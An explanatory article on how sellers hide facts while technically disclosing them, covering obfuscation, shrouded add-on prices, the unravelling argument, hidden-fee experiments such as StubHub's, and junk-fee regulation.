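# Hiding Facts While Disclosing Them: Obfuscation, Shrouding and Information Overload

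## Disclosure that does not inform

Truthful concealment means disclosing a fact in a form that makes the people who need it unlikely to notice or understand it. It can occur wherever one party knows something, may not lie about it, and reports to another party who has limited time to read, as lenders, insurers, listed companies and parties to a lawsuit do. Economists call the party that knows the fact the sender and the party that must act on the report the receiver, and since the late 1970s they have asked when a sender will volunteer everything it knows. Courts and regulators see the same conduct in fine print. More recently, the issue has come up for AI systems, whose long answers people often have to check in a hurry.

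A loan shows the possibilities. A lender offers a borrower $10,000 and charges a fee of $400. The borrower has half an hour before signing. The lender can draft the contract in four ways:

- The plain contract has the fee on page 1: "The borrower pays a fee of $400."
- The scattered contract never gives the figure. One clause sets a service charge of twice the reference rate on the amount advanced, another fixes the reference rate at 2 per cent, and a third defines the amount advanced as $10,000. Anyone who finds all three can work out the $400.
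- The buried contract has the same sentence as the plain one, on page 140 of 200.
- The silent contract has no mention of the fee, which the lender takes out of the money when paying it over.

The scattered and buried contracts are cases of truthful concealment. The silent contract omits the fee, and a lender who wrote "there are no fees" would be lying. Time and skill can overcome truthful concealment, but not an omission or a lie. A borrower with unlimited time who understands contracts well would get the right figure from the scattered and buried contracts, as they would from the plain one. They would learn nothing about the fee from the silent contract, however long they read, and the lie would mislead them more the more they trusted it. Whether truthful concealment also counts as deception is a separate question.

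### Obfuscation, shrouding and overload

Obfuscation means making a disclosed fact take more time or skill to work out than it needs to. The scattered contract is the pure case, since the lender could have done the multiplication for the borrower. *A search cost model of obfuscation* (Ellison and Wolitzky, 2012) defines it more narrowly, for prices, as an action that shoppers can't see and that increases the time they need to learn what a firm charges.

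Shrouding means keeping a fact, usually part of a price, out of view when people make a decision. The fact may be easy to understand, like the sentence on page 140. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) call a product attribute shrouded when the firm hides it even though revealing it would cost almost nothing. Their definition also covers some omissions. One of their examples is a bank that leaves minimum-balance fees out of its marketing material. The bank has still disclosed the fees if they appear in the account terms, but not if they appear nowhere.

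Information overload is the state of a receiver who has more material than they can process in the time available. A sender can cause it deliberately by adding pages, but it also happens unintentionally. In the buried contract, the lender shrouds the fee by overloading the borrower, but shrouding and overload can also occur separately. A two-page contract that refers to a schedule of charges on a website shrouds the fee without overloading anyone. If the first page instead lists sixty charges in bold type, it overloads the borrower even though every charge is in view.

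### The unravelling argument

Whether these tactics benefit the sender depends on how the receiver interprets them. The economic literature starts from an argument that hiding information should gain the sender nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave the argument its standard form. Economists call it unravelling, a word Viscusi had used for a labour-market example in 1978.

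Suppose lenders come in ten equally common qualities, numbered 1 to 10. A lender of quality 10 charges a $100 fee, and the fee rises by $100 with each step down in quality, reaching $1,000 at quality 1. Each lender can state its fee or keep quiet, but cannot lie. The borrower knows the range of fees and will accept a higher interest rate from a lender whose fee they expect to be low, so every lender wants its fee to seem as low as possible.

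If all ten lenders stay silent, the borrower can only expect the average quality of 5.5 and the average fee of $550 from each. The lender with the $100 fee is better off disclosing it, so it does. The borrower then knows that the silent lenders have qualities 1 to 9, which average 5, and the best of those nine has the same reason to disclose.

| Lenders still silent | Their average quality | Fee the borrower expects from silence | Fee of the best silent lender |
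|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | $550 | $100 |
| 1 to 9 | 5 | $600 | $200 |
| 1 to 8 | 4.5 | $650 | $300 |
| 1 to 7 | 4 | $700 | $400 |
| 1 to 6 | 3.5 | $750 | $500 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | $950 | $900 |
| 1 only | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

When the silent lenders have qualities 1 to *k*, their average quality is (*k* + 1)/2, which is less than *k* as long as *k* exceeds 1. The best silent lender therefore always gains by disclosing its fee, until only the worst lender is left, which does equally well either way. The borrower assumes that a silent lender charges $1,000, so the lender with the $400 fee puts it on page 1.

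These are steps of reasoning and need not take place over time. Grossman assumes that the buyer has never dealt with the seller before and never will again. The result holds for a monopolist as well as for a seller with rivals, because the pressure to disclose comes from the buyer's suspicion.

Vagueness does not help the sender either. In Grossman's model, a seller can report any set of qualities that includes the true one, so a seller of quality 7 may report "3, 6 or 7". The buyer reasons that a seller of quality 7 would have said so, then that a seller of quality 6 would have too, and concludes that the quality is 3. Grossman gives the example of a closed box of apples. A seller who says it holds at least six must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price.

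Milgrom's proof reaches the same result in fewer steps. Any lender can get an accurate estimate by disclosing exactly, so none will accept a lower one. A borrower who understands the lenders' motives is right on average, so the ten estimates must average 5.5. If one lender's estimate were too high, another's would have to be too low, and that lender would disclose instead. Every lender therefore gets an accurate estimate.

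This theory also leaves out how a disclosure is presented, as Grossman's notation shows. In that notation, a report is the set of possibilities it does not exclude. The plain, scattered and buried contracts all exclude every fee except $400, once the scattered contract's three clauses are put together, so the theory treats them as the same report. Only the silent contract leaves the whole range open. Milgrom states the general principle that, without extra assumptions, the form of a signal is "theoretically irrelevant to its ability to convey information". *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), a review of research on compulsory disclosure, concludes that details of delivery which look inconsequential to an economist can matter a great deal in practice.

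### What the argument assumes about the receiver

The three most important assumptions are that reading takes no time or effort, that the receiver knows the sender has the facts, and that the receiver assumes the worst about anything unclear.

Grossman explicitly restricts the argument to facts that cost almost nothing to communicate and verify, such as the weight of a diamond. This excludes a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, because explaining it properly might take four years of medical school. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists further conditions, including that quality has a single dimension, that buyers know how good and bad products are distributed, and that the seller pays nothing to disclose. If disclosure does cost the seller something, the argument fails only in part, since sellers above some threshold of quality still disclose while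 the rest stay silent.

The second assumption fails when some senders don't have the information. *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises Dye's 1985 result that low-quality sellers then stay silent and pass for uninformed ones. Dranove and Jin point out that mandatory disclosure may also discourage companies from investigating, since they must publish whatever they find. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects. These problems matter little for the loan, because everybody knows that lenders know their own fees.

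There is direct evidence against the third assumption, at least when the sender is silent. Before the United States made fat content on food labels compulsory in the 1990s, the brands of salad dressing whose makers listed it voluntarily were mostly low-fat. Mathios found that fattier dressings lost market share once the rule applied. Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2004), in *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention*, take this as a sign that shoppers had not been suspicious enough, since a suspicious shopper would already have inferred a high fat content from the missing figure.

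Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the same thing in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each round the sender saw a secret number and either reported it truthfully or left the message blank, and the receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high, whatever the true number. In the main sessions, with 324 participants and numbers from 1 to 5, senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time but 2s only 44.5% of the time. With full unravelling, they would always have reported the 2s. Withholding low numbers worked in the senders' favour. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, receivers who saw a blank message guessed 3.4 on average, while the withheld numbers averaged 2.6. With full unravelling, both averages would have been 1.

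So receivers lowered their guesses when a sender stayed silent, but not far enough. Feedback helped in the five-number game, where people who learned the true number after every round guessed 1.9 for a blank message, compared with about 2.3 for people who didn't. Jin and colleagues note that people buy houses and cars too rarely to learn this way. The same is presumably true of most borrowers.

### How each form of concealment gets past the sceptic

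The silent contract works on a borrower who drops the third assumption and takes a missing fee to mean no fee, or an average one. The scattered and buried contracts take effort to read, but a borrower who cannot get through one in half an hour can still notice that the lender could have put the figure on page 1. A sceptical borrower will treat the unread clauses as silence and assume a fee of $1,000, so the lender with the $400 fee will prefer to state it plainly. Gabaix and Laibson make this point about models in which finding a price takes effort: a rational shopper who sees a firm deliberately keeping that effort high concludes that the firm has something to hide. A sender can hide a fact from such a receiver only if the argument fails at some further point.

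For obfuscation, one such failure is that the receiver may not see it happening. The shoppers in Ellison and Wolitzky's models are fully rational, but obfuscation is still profitable because they cannot observe how much time a firm has added to the task of learning its price. The other is that complexity often has an innocent explanation. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) starts from evidence that company managers write complicated reports sometimes to obscure and sometimes because they have more to convey. A reader who assumed the worst of every difficult document would be wrong about many of them. The borrower with the scattered contract faces this problem, since an honest lawyer might also define a service charge by reference to a rate and an amount so that one clause covers loans of every size. Obfuscation can also work because receivers are naive. *Complex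 Disclosure* (2022) describes an experiment by the same three economists who ran the secret-number game. Senders had to report truthfully but could make their reports complicated, and they did so more than half the time and profited by it.

The assumption that buyers can read everything fails under overload, and good reasoning cannot fully make up for what they miss. In Milgrom's second model, the buyer can take in only *k* facts out of *N*, and in equilibrium the salesman always presents the *k* most favourable. Say that there are 200 facts and the buyer has time for five. The buyer correctly concludes that each of the other 195 is no better than the weakest of the five shown, but cannot tell which are middling and which are ruinous, as they could with unlimited time. In the buried contract, unlike in the model, the lender hands over all 200 pages. But the lender still chooses their order,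 so a borrower who starts at the front and stops after half an hour has read the lender's selection.

Some receivers also overlook facts that a sender has disclosed. Hirshleifer and colleagues call this cue neglect and distinguish it from analytic failure, in which some receivers ignore the meaning of the sender's silence. In their model, analytic failure reduces disclosure because it makes silence safer. Cue neglect increases disclosure, because a sender loses less by publishing bad news when some of the audience will not take it in. The number of facts a sender discloses can therefore be a poor guide to how many its receivers have learned.

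In Gabaix and Laibson's account, shrouding depends only on the third assumption. If every customer is rational, all firms reveal their extra charges in equilibrium, by the unravelling argument. Shrouding can last only if some customers are "myopic", meaning that they consider an extra charge if they see it but otherwise don't think about it. A myopic borrower draws no conclusion from the absence of a fee on page 1, because it hasn't occurred to them that there might be one. A lender can therefore keep such a borrower from considering the fee by disclosing it on page 140, even in a sentence that takes five seconds to read.

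## Shrouded attributes, or prices kept out of view

Borrowers' myopia explains why a lender might put its fee on page 140, but not why rival lenders keep quiet about it. A competitor with plain prices could advertise the hidden fee and win the lender's customers, and some economists expect this to happen. Gabaix and Laibson built a model in which competitors don't advertise the hidden fee, even when advertising costs nothing.

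The model has a cheap main product, the base good, and an expensive extra, the add-on. Printers and ink are the standard example. Gabaix and Laibson report that ink cartridges cost ten times as much as the printer over its life, and that only 3% of owners in one survey said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. On Hewlett-Packard's website at the time, finding that cost took more clicks from a printer's home page than finding any other information about the printer.

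Each firm sets prices for the base good and the add-on, and either advertises the add-on price or shrouds it. Customers then choose a firm. Sophisticated customers, unlike myopic ones, always take the add-on into account, and if they can't see its price, they correctly assume it is as high as the firm can make it. Anyone who expects an expensive add-on can, with some effort, arrange to do without it. Finally, everyone sees the add-on price, and customers who made no other arrangements pay it.

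### The hotel example and the curse of debiasing

Gabaix and Laibson illustrate the model with a Hilton room that costs $100 to supply. Guests also spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. If all guests are myopic, they compare hotels on the room price alone. Competition forces Hilton to give the $20 back as a discount, so it advertises rooms at $80 and breaks even.

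A rival chain called Transparent charges $100 for a room and nothing for extras, and runs advertisements warning travellers about Hilton's add-on prices. Travellers who take in the warning can avoid those prices by bringing a mobile phone and coming by taxi instead of parking a rental car, an inconvenience they would pay $10 to avoid. They still choose Hilton, because its $80 room plus the $10 inconvenience comes to $90, less than Transparent's price. To win them over, Transparent would have to charge less than $90 for a room that costs $100 to supply.

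Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. Correcting a customer's mistake helps the customer but makes that customer less profitable to every firm. Transparent would gain no guests from its campaign and would lose the money it spent on it. Hilton loses $20 on each guest who has learned to avoid the extras, so it has no reason to educate customers either. It also can't turn these guests away, because it can't tell them apart from other guests when they book.

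The example starts with only myopic guests, but the same reasoning gives a condition for a mixed population. Let α be the share of guests who are myopic. Only they buy extras, so the average guest brings in 20α dollars on top of the room price, and competition lowers that price to 100 − 20α. A sophisticated guest pays the room price and bears $10 of inconvenience. The total is less than Transparent's $100 if 20α is greater than 10, that is, if more than half of guests are myopic.

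| Share of guests who are myopic | Hilton's room price | Total for a myopic guest | Total for a sophisticated guest, with inconvenience | Sophisticated guest's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $100 | $90 (a newly educated guest) | Hilton |
| 75% | $85 | $105 | $95 | Hilton |
| 50% | $90 | $110 | $100 | Indifferent |
| 25% | $95 | $115 | $105 | Transparent |

In the general case, avoiding the add-on costs *e*, and *p̄* is the highest price a firm can charge for it before customers leave or regulators intervene. There is an equilibrium in which every firm shrouds if α is greater than *e*/*p̄*, which is 10/20 in this example. If α is below that ratio, there is an equilibrium in which hotels advertise their add-on prices and cut them to $10, so nobody avoids the add-ons. Rooms then cost $90, and every guest pays $100 in total.

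Sceptical buyers force sellers to disclose in the unravelling argument, but the sophisticated guests in the hotel example protect only themselves, and the myopic guests subsidise their cheap rooms. When 75% of guests are myopic, a sophisticated guest ends up $10 better off than a myopic one. The sophisticated quarter also each waste $10 worth of effort avoiding services that cost the hotel nothing to provide.

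A credit card offer from the bank Chase worked in much the same way. Chase advertised 0% interest on balances that customers transferred from other cards. The fine print disclosed that Chase could apply payments to the balances with the lowest rates first. Customers who also shopped with the card therefore kept paying interest on purchases until they had paid off the whole transferred balance. Customers who understood the terms got a free loan by transferring a balance and never buying anything with the card.

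### Whether competition informs buyers

The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that competition should eliminate arrangements of this kind. A manufacturer could raise the price of its equipment towards cost, lower the price of supplies and repairs, and tell buyers that the total was at or below the market level. This would remove the waste, and the manufacturer could keep part of the saving as profit.

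Gabaix and Laibson agree that the waste exists, but point out that the saving has to exceed the discount sophisticated buyers already get. In the hotel example, Transparent can save a sophisticated guest $10 of inconvenience, while Hilton offers a discount of 20α dollars. Shapiro's strategy therefore works if few customers are myopic or if informed customers find the add-on hard to avoid.

Experience should gradually reduce the number of myopic customers. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence from retail banking that people pay fewer add-on fees the longer they have been with a bank. They expect any particular fee to become less shrouded over time. But new customers keep arriving, people forget, and firms invent new fees.

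Buyers can't avoid some charges, such as a mutual fund's annual management fee, even if they understand them. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017) model such charges in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*. Naive buyers in the model ignore the extra charge unless a firm reveals it, and a single firm can reveal every firm's charges to every buyer for free. These assumptions are very favourable to Shapiro's view. The model adds a floor below which firms can't cut the advertised price. For example, US law prevents mutual funds from giving new investors a discount at the expense of existing ones, so the entry charge can't go below zero. Credit card companies also face a floor, because paying people to sign up would attract customers who took the money and never used the card.

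Without a binding floor on the advertised price, competition lowers that price until the hidden revenue has gone back to buyers, as it did with the $80 room. Firms then make no profit from shrouding and would gain nothing by ending it. If the floor binds, they keep some of the hidden revenue, and each firm compares its share of that profit with what it could earn by disclosing the hidden price to everyone and undercutting its rivals.

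Take an invented bank account that costs $50 a year to run, has an advertised price of zero and carries $150 a year in charges that customers overlook. The account is worth $80 to a customer, compared with the next best option. All the banks together make $100 per customer, and each gets a fraction *s* of the market. A bank that revealed the charges could sell the account to everybody for $80 and earn $30 per customer. It stays quiet if 100*s* is at least 30. In the general form, a firm shrouds if

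*s* × (lowest advertised price + hidden charge − cost) ≥ value to the buyer − cost.

Three equal banks would each earn $33 per customer in the market by staying quiet, so all three would keep the charges hidden. With four banks, each would earn only $25, and one would reveal the charges. So more firms can make a market transparent, as Shapiro expected. But if the account were worth only $40 to customers, no bank could sell it at a profit once customers understood the price. The charges would then stay hidden with any number of banks. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that if charges stay hidden in a market with many firms, the product is probably worth less than it costs to provide.

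A better product elsewhere can have the same effect. Suppose sophisticated investors buy cheap index funds while naive investors buy expensive managed funds. A firm that exposed the fees of managed funds would send its customers to index funds, on which competition leaves almost no margin. Even a specialist in index funds gains little by educating people, unless its costs are lower than those of other specialists. Vanguard, an American company known for index funds, has made limited efforts to teach investors about fees, and Heidhues and colleagues think this fits the argument. Sophisticated investors put no pressure on managed funds because they have already left that market.

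So competition can be expected to lead firms to tell buyers about an unavoidable charge when the product is worth its cost, many firms sell it, and no better alternative draws informed buyers away. For an avoidable add-on, disclosure depends on the share of myopic buyers and how much money or effort it takes to avoid the charge.

### Field evidence

Both models assume that many people overlook charges that are out of view. Researchers have tested this with shipping fees, sales taxes and ticket fees. Informed buyers can't avoid these charges and still buy the product from the same seller, so the experiments don't test the curse of debiasing.

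In an online auction, a bidder who cares about the total should bid a dollar less for every dollar of shipping. Hossain and Morgan (2006), in *Plus Shipping and Handling*, sold matched pairs of CDs and Xbox games on eBay with different splits between the item price and the shipping charge. Buyers responded more to the item price than to shipping. Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, varied the size of the shipping charge and how openly the seller disclosed it. Raising a hidden charge increased the seller's revenue, which would not have happened if bidders had been fully sceptical. But sellers with low charges did better by disclosing them, so bidders did not assume that undisclosed shipping was free. The number of bidders did not explain either result.

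People might also treat shipping as a separate expense even when they can see it, a habit economists call mental accounting. In an earlier working paper, Hossain and Morgan's *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, the split between item price and shipping stopped affecting revenue once the listing displayed the shipping charge, which suggests that the effect came from concealment rather than mental accounting.

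Sales tax is a useful comparison because no seller sets it. American shops usually leave it off the shelf price and add it at the till. For *Salience and Taxation* (2009), Chetty, Looney and Kroft put extra tags on about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants in a Californian supermarket for three weeks in early 2006. Each tag repeated the shelf price and gave the total with the 7.375% tax. The managers expected lower sales, so they kept the experiment short and away from their best-selling products.

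Sales of the tagged products fell by about 8% relative to other toiletries in the same aisles and toiletries in two similar shops nearby. Chetty and colleagues compared this drop with the effect of an ordinary price rise. A 1% increase in the price of these products lowers sales by 1% to 1.5%, so a price rise as large as the tax would have lowered them by about 7% to 11%. Pointing out a tax that customers were already paying had nearly the same effect as raising the price by that amount, which implies that most customers normally ignored the tax.

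The customers knew about the tax but didn't use that knowledge while looking at the shelf. In a survey, the median shopper gave the right answer for seven out of eight products when asked whether the tax applied.

The hundreds of new tags in the experiment might have put people off for other reasons, so Chetty and colleagues also looked at beer sales across US states from 1970 to 2003. Increases in excise tax, which is part of the shelf price, reduced beer consumption roughly ten times as much as similar increases in sales tax. That difference persisted for years, so the neglect of sales tax was probably not just a reaction to unfamiliar tags.

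The largest of these experiments took place on StubHub, a ticket resale website. StubHub had shown prices with all fees included since January 2014. For ten days in August 2015, it randomly assigned half of its American visitors to a version that hid the fees, about 15% of the ticket price, until checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2018) analysed the data on several million users.

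| Outcome | Effect of showing fees only at checkout |
|---|---|
| Revenue per visitor | +20.6% |
| Chance of buying at least once | +14.1% |
| Spending per buyer | +5.4% |
| Revenue per visitor, among users with ten or more earlier visits | +15.1% |

Visitors who did not see the fees at first were more likely to select a ticket, but also more likely to leave once the fees appeared. About 19% of those who reached the final review page completed the purchase, compared with 33% of visitors who had seen the full price from the start. But the additional visitors who reached that page more than made up for those who left.

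Showing fees only at checkout also led people to buy better seats. Someone with $100 to spend might pick a $100 ticket and find at checkout that it costs $115. They could go back and look for one listed at $87, but fewer than a quarter of the visitors returned to the listings. Those who did had to work out the fee for each new ticket. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the additional revenue to people buying more expensive tickets. Earlier studies had mostly looked at products with little choice of quality.

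Experience helped only a little, as the last row of the table shows. Frequent users are not a random sample, but a second comparison supports this conclusion. On September 1, 2015, StubHub began showing fees late in the purchase across the whole site. Over the next three months, buyers who had seen fees this late during the experiment spent as much per purchase as buyers who had not.

A study of 34,000 customers of a German cinema found that hiding a surcharge for 3D films until checkout had no overall effect. More people started a purchase, but enough of them dropped out to cancel the gain. The researchers argued that hidden fees matter less online, where people usually have one product in mind and can easily click back. Blake and colleagues (2020) reply that clicking back was just as easy on StubHub. They also report similar results from a 2012 StubHub experiment, which assigned fee displays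 by event instead of by user and ran when the site normally showed fees late. The cinema result still suggests that the effect depends on the market, since comparing hundreds of seats with different fees is harder than deciding whether to see one film.

StubHub's history also bears on the argument about competition. For about 20 months it was a real-life version of Transparent, showing its fees upfront while Ticketmaster and other sites added theirs late. It gave up the policy right after an experiment showed how much revenue late fees brought in.

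### Rules that require the full price

Sellers may be more willing to show full prices if their rivals have to do the same. Kelley Drye's *FTC Releases Narrowed Junk Fees Rule for Ticketing and Lodging* recounts that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed requiring full prices across the whole economy, then narrowed the final rule to two industries fourteen months later. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025) covers short-term lodging and tickets for live events. Since May 12, 2025, businesses in those industries that display a price have had to clearly display the total, including all mandatory fees. They also must not misrepresent what a fee is for.

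In an early case, the FTC alleged that StubHub advertised tickets without their mandatory fees from May 12 to May 14, 2025. Berg's *StubHub To Pay $10M Over Hidden NFL Ticket Fees, FTC Says* (2026) reports that the agency accused the company of deliberately waiting to show full prices to gain an advantage over competitors when the National Football League published its schedule. StubHub agreed in April 2026 to pay $10 million and neither admitted nor denied the allegations (Consumer Finance Monitor, *StubHub to Pay $10 Million for Failing to Disclose Full Price*, 2026). If the FTC was right, StubHub thought that leaving out fees for three days while rivals showed full prices was worth some legal risk.

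The United Kingdom has a broader ban on drip pricing, the practice of adding mandatory fees during a purchase. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, traders in most consumer markets have had to include these fees in the advertised price since April 2025. If they can't calculate a fee in advance, they must explain how they will work it out. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

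The published figures for the American rule's benefits are forecasts. Consumer Federation of America's *FTC Junk Fees Rule Takes Effect Today* puts the savings at $11 billion over ten years and more than 50 million hours a year. StubHub's experiment is a rough guide to how buyers might respond. Visitors who saw the full price at once spent about 17% less than the others, but they could still go to other sites that seemed cheaper, which an industry-wide rule prevents. Sellers began listing better seats after StubHub switched to late fees in 2015, and they might list worse ones under the new rule.

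The requirement to include fees in the advertised price applies only to charges that every buyer must pay. It doesn't cover printer ink, hotel phone calls or overdrafts, because spending on these depends on what the customer does later. Gabaix and Laibson doubted that regulators could make bank fees visible, since an account gives access to thousands of services and no single figure sums up their cost. Regulators can instead cap the add-on price. Singapore did this for international calls from hotel rooms, limiting the mark-up to 30 Singapore cents, but Gabaix and Laibson warn that such caps are often counterproductive.

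## Sellers who make prices hard to compare

StubHub's fees were easy to understand once a buyer saw them. Other sellers show every charge from the start but make the total slow to work out or hard to compare with a rival's. In 1997 Scott Adams, the cartoonist behind *Dilbert*, coined the word "confusopoly" for a group of companies that sell nearly identical products and confuse customers instead of competing on price.

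Ellison and Wolitzky present two models in which each seller, acting alone, profits from taking up more of a buyer's time. They use these models to answer the objection that companies able to agree on confusing everyone could simply agree on high prices, and that without an agreement, any one of them could seemingly win customers by being easy to understand.

### Why a seller would waste a buyer's time

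In both models, several sellers offer the same product. For some buyers, seeing all the prices is no burden, perhaps because they are experts or enjoy shopping. The others have to visit sellers one at a time. Some of the time each visit takes is unavoidable, such as the drive to the store. The seller controls the rest and can lengthen it, for example by having its staff talk longer before quoting a price or by writing a longer list of fees.

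Even without obfuscation, the sellers charge different prices, because a low price attracts buyers who compare and a high price earns more from those who don't. A buyer with a high quote can always try another seller, which limits how high prices can go.

In the first model, shopping becomes more tiresome the longer it lasts, so time spent at one shop makes visiting the next more tiresome. Suppose the highest price in the market is $40, and a buyer who hears it is only just willing to pay instead of looking elsewhere. A shop charging $40 can then raise its price slightly and still make the sale if it also keeps the buyer slightly longer, because the extra time makes another visit less appealing. It loses no buyers who compare prices, because it had none at $40. The same reasoning applies at every higher price until the highest price in the market reaches what a monopolist would charge.

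In an invented example, two shops sell the same lamp, which costs them nothing to supply. Buyers will pay up to $60 for it. A third of buyers see both prices without spending any time. The rest dislike *t* minutes of shopping as much as losing 0.2*t* + 0.005*t*² dollars, which is $6 for 20 minutes and $16 for 40.

Let *h* be the highest price either shop charges. A shop charging *h* sells only to the non-comparing buyers who visit it first, who are a third of all buyers. A shop charging a lower price *p* also sells to the comparing third if its rival is more expensive. The shops are willing to vary their prices only if each price earns the same profit:

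*p* × (1/3 + 1/3 × chance that the rival charges more than *p*) = *h* × 1/3.

The chance that the rival charges less than *p* is therefore 2 − *h*/*p*. Prices range from *h*/2 to *h* and average about 0.69*h*, so a buyer quoted *h* can expect to save about 0.31*h* by getting a second quote.

With *h* at $60, the expected saving is $18.41. If each visit takes at least 29 minutes, the second costs more than this saving, so buyers stop at the first shop. But if each visit takes more than about 44 minutes, even the first isn't worth making. The shops therefore add enough time to keep each visit between 29 and about 44 minutes.

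| Unavoidable minutes per visit | Average price if shops can't add time | Average price if they can | Minutes each shop adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $22.59 | $41.59 | 9 to 24 |
| 10 | $7.91 | $41.59 | 19 to 34 |
| 2 | $1.04 | $41.59 | 27 to 42 |

If the shops couldn't add time, faster shopping would make the lamps far cheaper. When they can, they add back the minutes buyers would have saved, and the price doesn't change. Ellison and Wolitzky prove this for any number of sellers, as long as shopping is quick enough to be worth starting. Buyers who compare for free also pay more than they would without obfuscation. Faster shopping can still save the other buyers time. If the unavoidable part of a visit took 40 minutes, the shops would have little reason to add more, so cutting it to 29 could save a buyer 11 minutes.

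In the second model, buyers don't get more tired as they shop, but they don't know how long a quote normally takes. Suppose a homeowner who wants a new kitchen expects every contractor to add an hour of unnecessary discussion. If the first quote takes three hours, the homeowner concludes that two were necessary and that the next quote will also take three. If the contractor dropped the extra hour, the quote would take two hours. The homeowner, still assuming an hour of padding, would then expect the next quote to take only two hours and might get another. So contractors keep padding even though the homeowner knows about it.

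Contractors in this model usually add more time to a quote than they need to. Because they don't know how long customers will think a quote should take, they add enough to discourage a second quote even when the necessary part is short. This can put people off getting any quote unless prices are fairly low. More excess padding can therefore lower prices and still leave both buyers and sellers worse off.

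The exact result in the table depends on obfuscation costing the seller nothing. Mattress stores get manufacturers to sell the same mattress under a different name in each store, which presumably costs something, and a complicated fee schedule leads to more questions and complaints. When obfuscation is costly, the cheapest sellers don't use it, and the highest price usually stays below the monopoly level. Real customers can also walk out if a quote takes much longer than expected.

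### Whether more sellers would help

A monopolist has no reason to obfuscate in this way, because its customers cannot buy elsewhere. In several models, having many sellers makes prices more confusing.

Carlin (2009), in *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets*, assumes that complexity stops some buyers from learning the prices in a market. In the model, sellers tend to add complexity as competition increases. To see how this can happen, suppose that informed buyers go to the cheapest seller and uninformed buyers pick one at random. A seller with the median price is cheaper than a single rival half the time, but cheaper than all of nine rivals only once in 512 times. Its share of the uninformed buyers falls much less, from a half to a tenth. A seller gains from confusing buyers whenever its chance of being the cheapest of *n* sellers is below 1/*n*. This is true for the more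 expensive half of the price distribution when there are two sellers, and for all but the cheapest 23% when there are ten.

*Competition over agents with boundedly rational expectations* (Spiegler, 2006) models buyers who judge each offer by a single feature rather than searching rationally. A customer choosing a bank, for example, checks the fee for one randomly chosen service at every bank and picks the bank where it is lowest. Afterwards the customer uses many services and pays the fee for each.

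Suppose each service creates a gain of $1, which the fee divides between bank and customer. There are three banks, and at two of them the customer's share varies evenly across services from nothing to the full dollar. If the third bank gives customers 50 cents on every service, it beats both rivals and wins a quarter of the customers. If it gives them the full dollar on half of its services and nothing on the other half, it wins half of the customers. It keeps an average of 50 cents per service either way, so uneven fees double its profit.

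When all the banks reason like this, customers get half of the gain on average, however many banks there are. Adding banks only makes the fees more uneven. Spiegler calculates that with six banks, customers get the full gain on about 49% of services and at most about a tenth on any other. Banks do compete properly on features that everyone checks, such as an account's main interest rate.

Sellers can also make prices hard to compare by stating them in different formats. One grocer might price apples by the piece and another by the kilogram. *Price Competition with Consumer Confusion* (Chioveanu and Zhou, 2013) models this tactic and finds that it works best with few sellers. When there are many sellers and only two formats, each seller has to share a format with some of its rivals. It then does better with a format that is confusing even when everyone uses it, such as a price with several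 separate fees. Adding sellers can therefore raise the industry's profits. Consistent with the model, the average price of American funds that track the S&P index rose between 1995 and 1999 as the market became less concentrated, though new funds may also have attracted a different kind of investor.

In Ellison and Wolitzky's first model, by contrast, adding sellers reduces obfuscation once there are enough of them. Prices rise as more sellers enter, so buyers save less by getting a second quote, and sellers need less obfuscation to keep them from seeking one. *Choice Complexity and Market Competition* (Spiegler, 2016), a review of this literature, nevertheless concludes that the models it covers suggest more obfuscation under stronger competition.

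Buyers can also push sellers towards clarity. *Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods* (Gaudeul and Sugden, 2009) starts from the observation that people often consider only the options they can compare easily. If most grocers price apples by the kilogram, these shoppers will ignore a grocer who prices them by the piece. This gives sellers a reason to adopt a common format, which weakens Adams's claim that companies with similar products will end up confusing their customers.

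### Computer memory on Pricewatch

Complicated prices, like the scattered loan contract, can have an innocent explanation. A phone company may need several tariffs to serve both light and heavy users, and separate bank fees let customers pay only for what they use.

Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied Pricewatch, a website that listed computer parts from cheapest to most expensive. They recorded its prices for memory modules every hour from May 2000 to May 2001, and obtained sales and cost figures from a company that ran two of the listed shops. Buyers were very sensitive to price. A 1% increase in a shop's price for the lowest-quality modules reduced its sales of them by about 17% to 33%, depending on the type. For one type, a shop that dropped from first to seventh on the list lost 83% of its sales.

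Sellers found many ways to avoid competing on the listed price. When Pricewatch ranked offers without shipping, some charged $1 for a module and $40 to send it. Pricewatch then required every seller to offer ground shipping for at most $11. One company responded by warning that orders with standard shipping had low priority and might take two weeks to arrive. Other sellers offered no warranty and kept 20% of the price of returned goods, and some honoured the listed price only by phone. On some websites, Ellison and Ellison never found the listed price.

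The most popular tactic was to advertise a poor product and persuade visitors to buy a better one. Part of this was innocent, because customers wanted different qualities, but that doesn't explain why sellers offered such poor modules when better ones sometimes cost only a dollar or two more wholesale. The company that supplied the data occasionally sent customers a better module than they had ordered, without telling them, because that cost less than handling returns. Sellers also listed processors without fans, which an experienced installer can attach in less than a minute, though a beginner might ruin a $200 chip trying.

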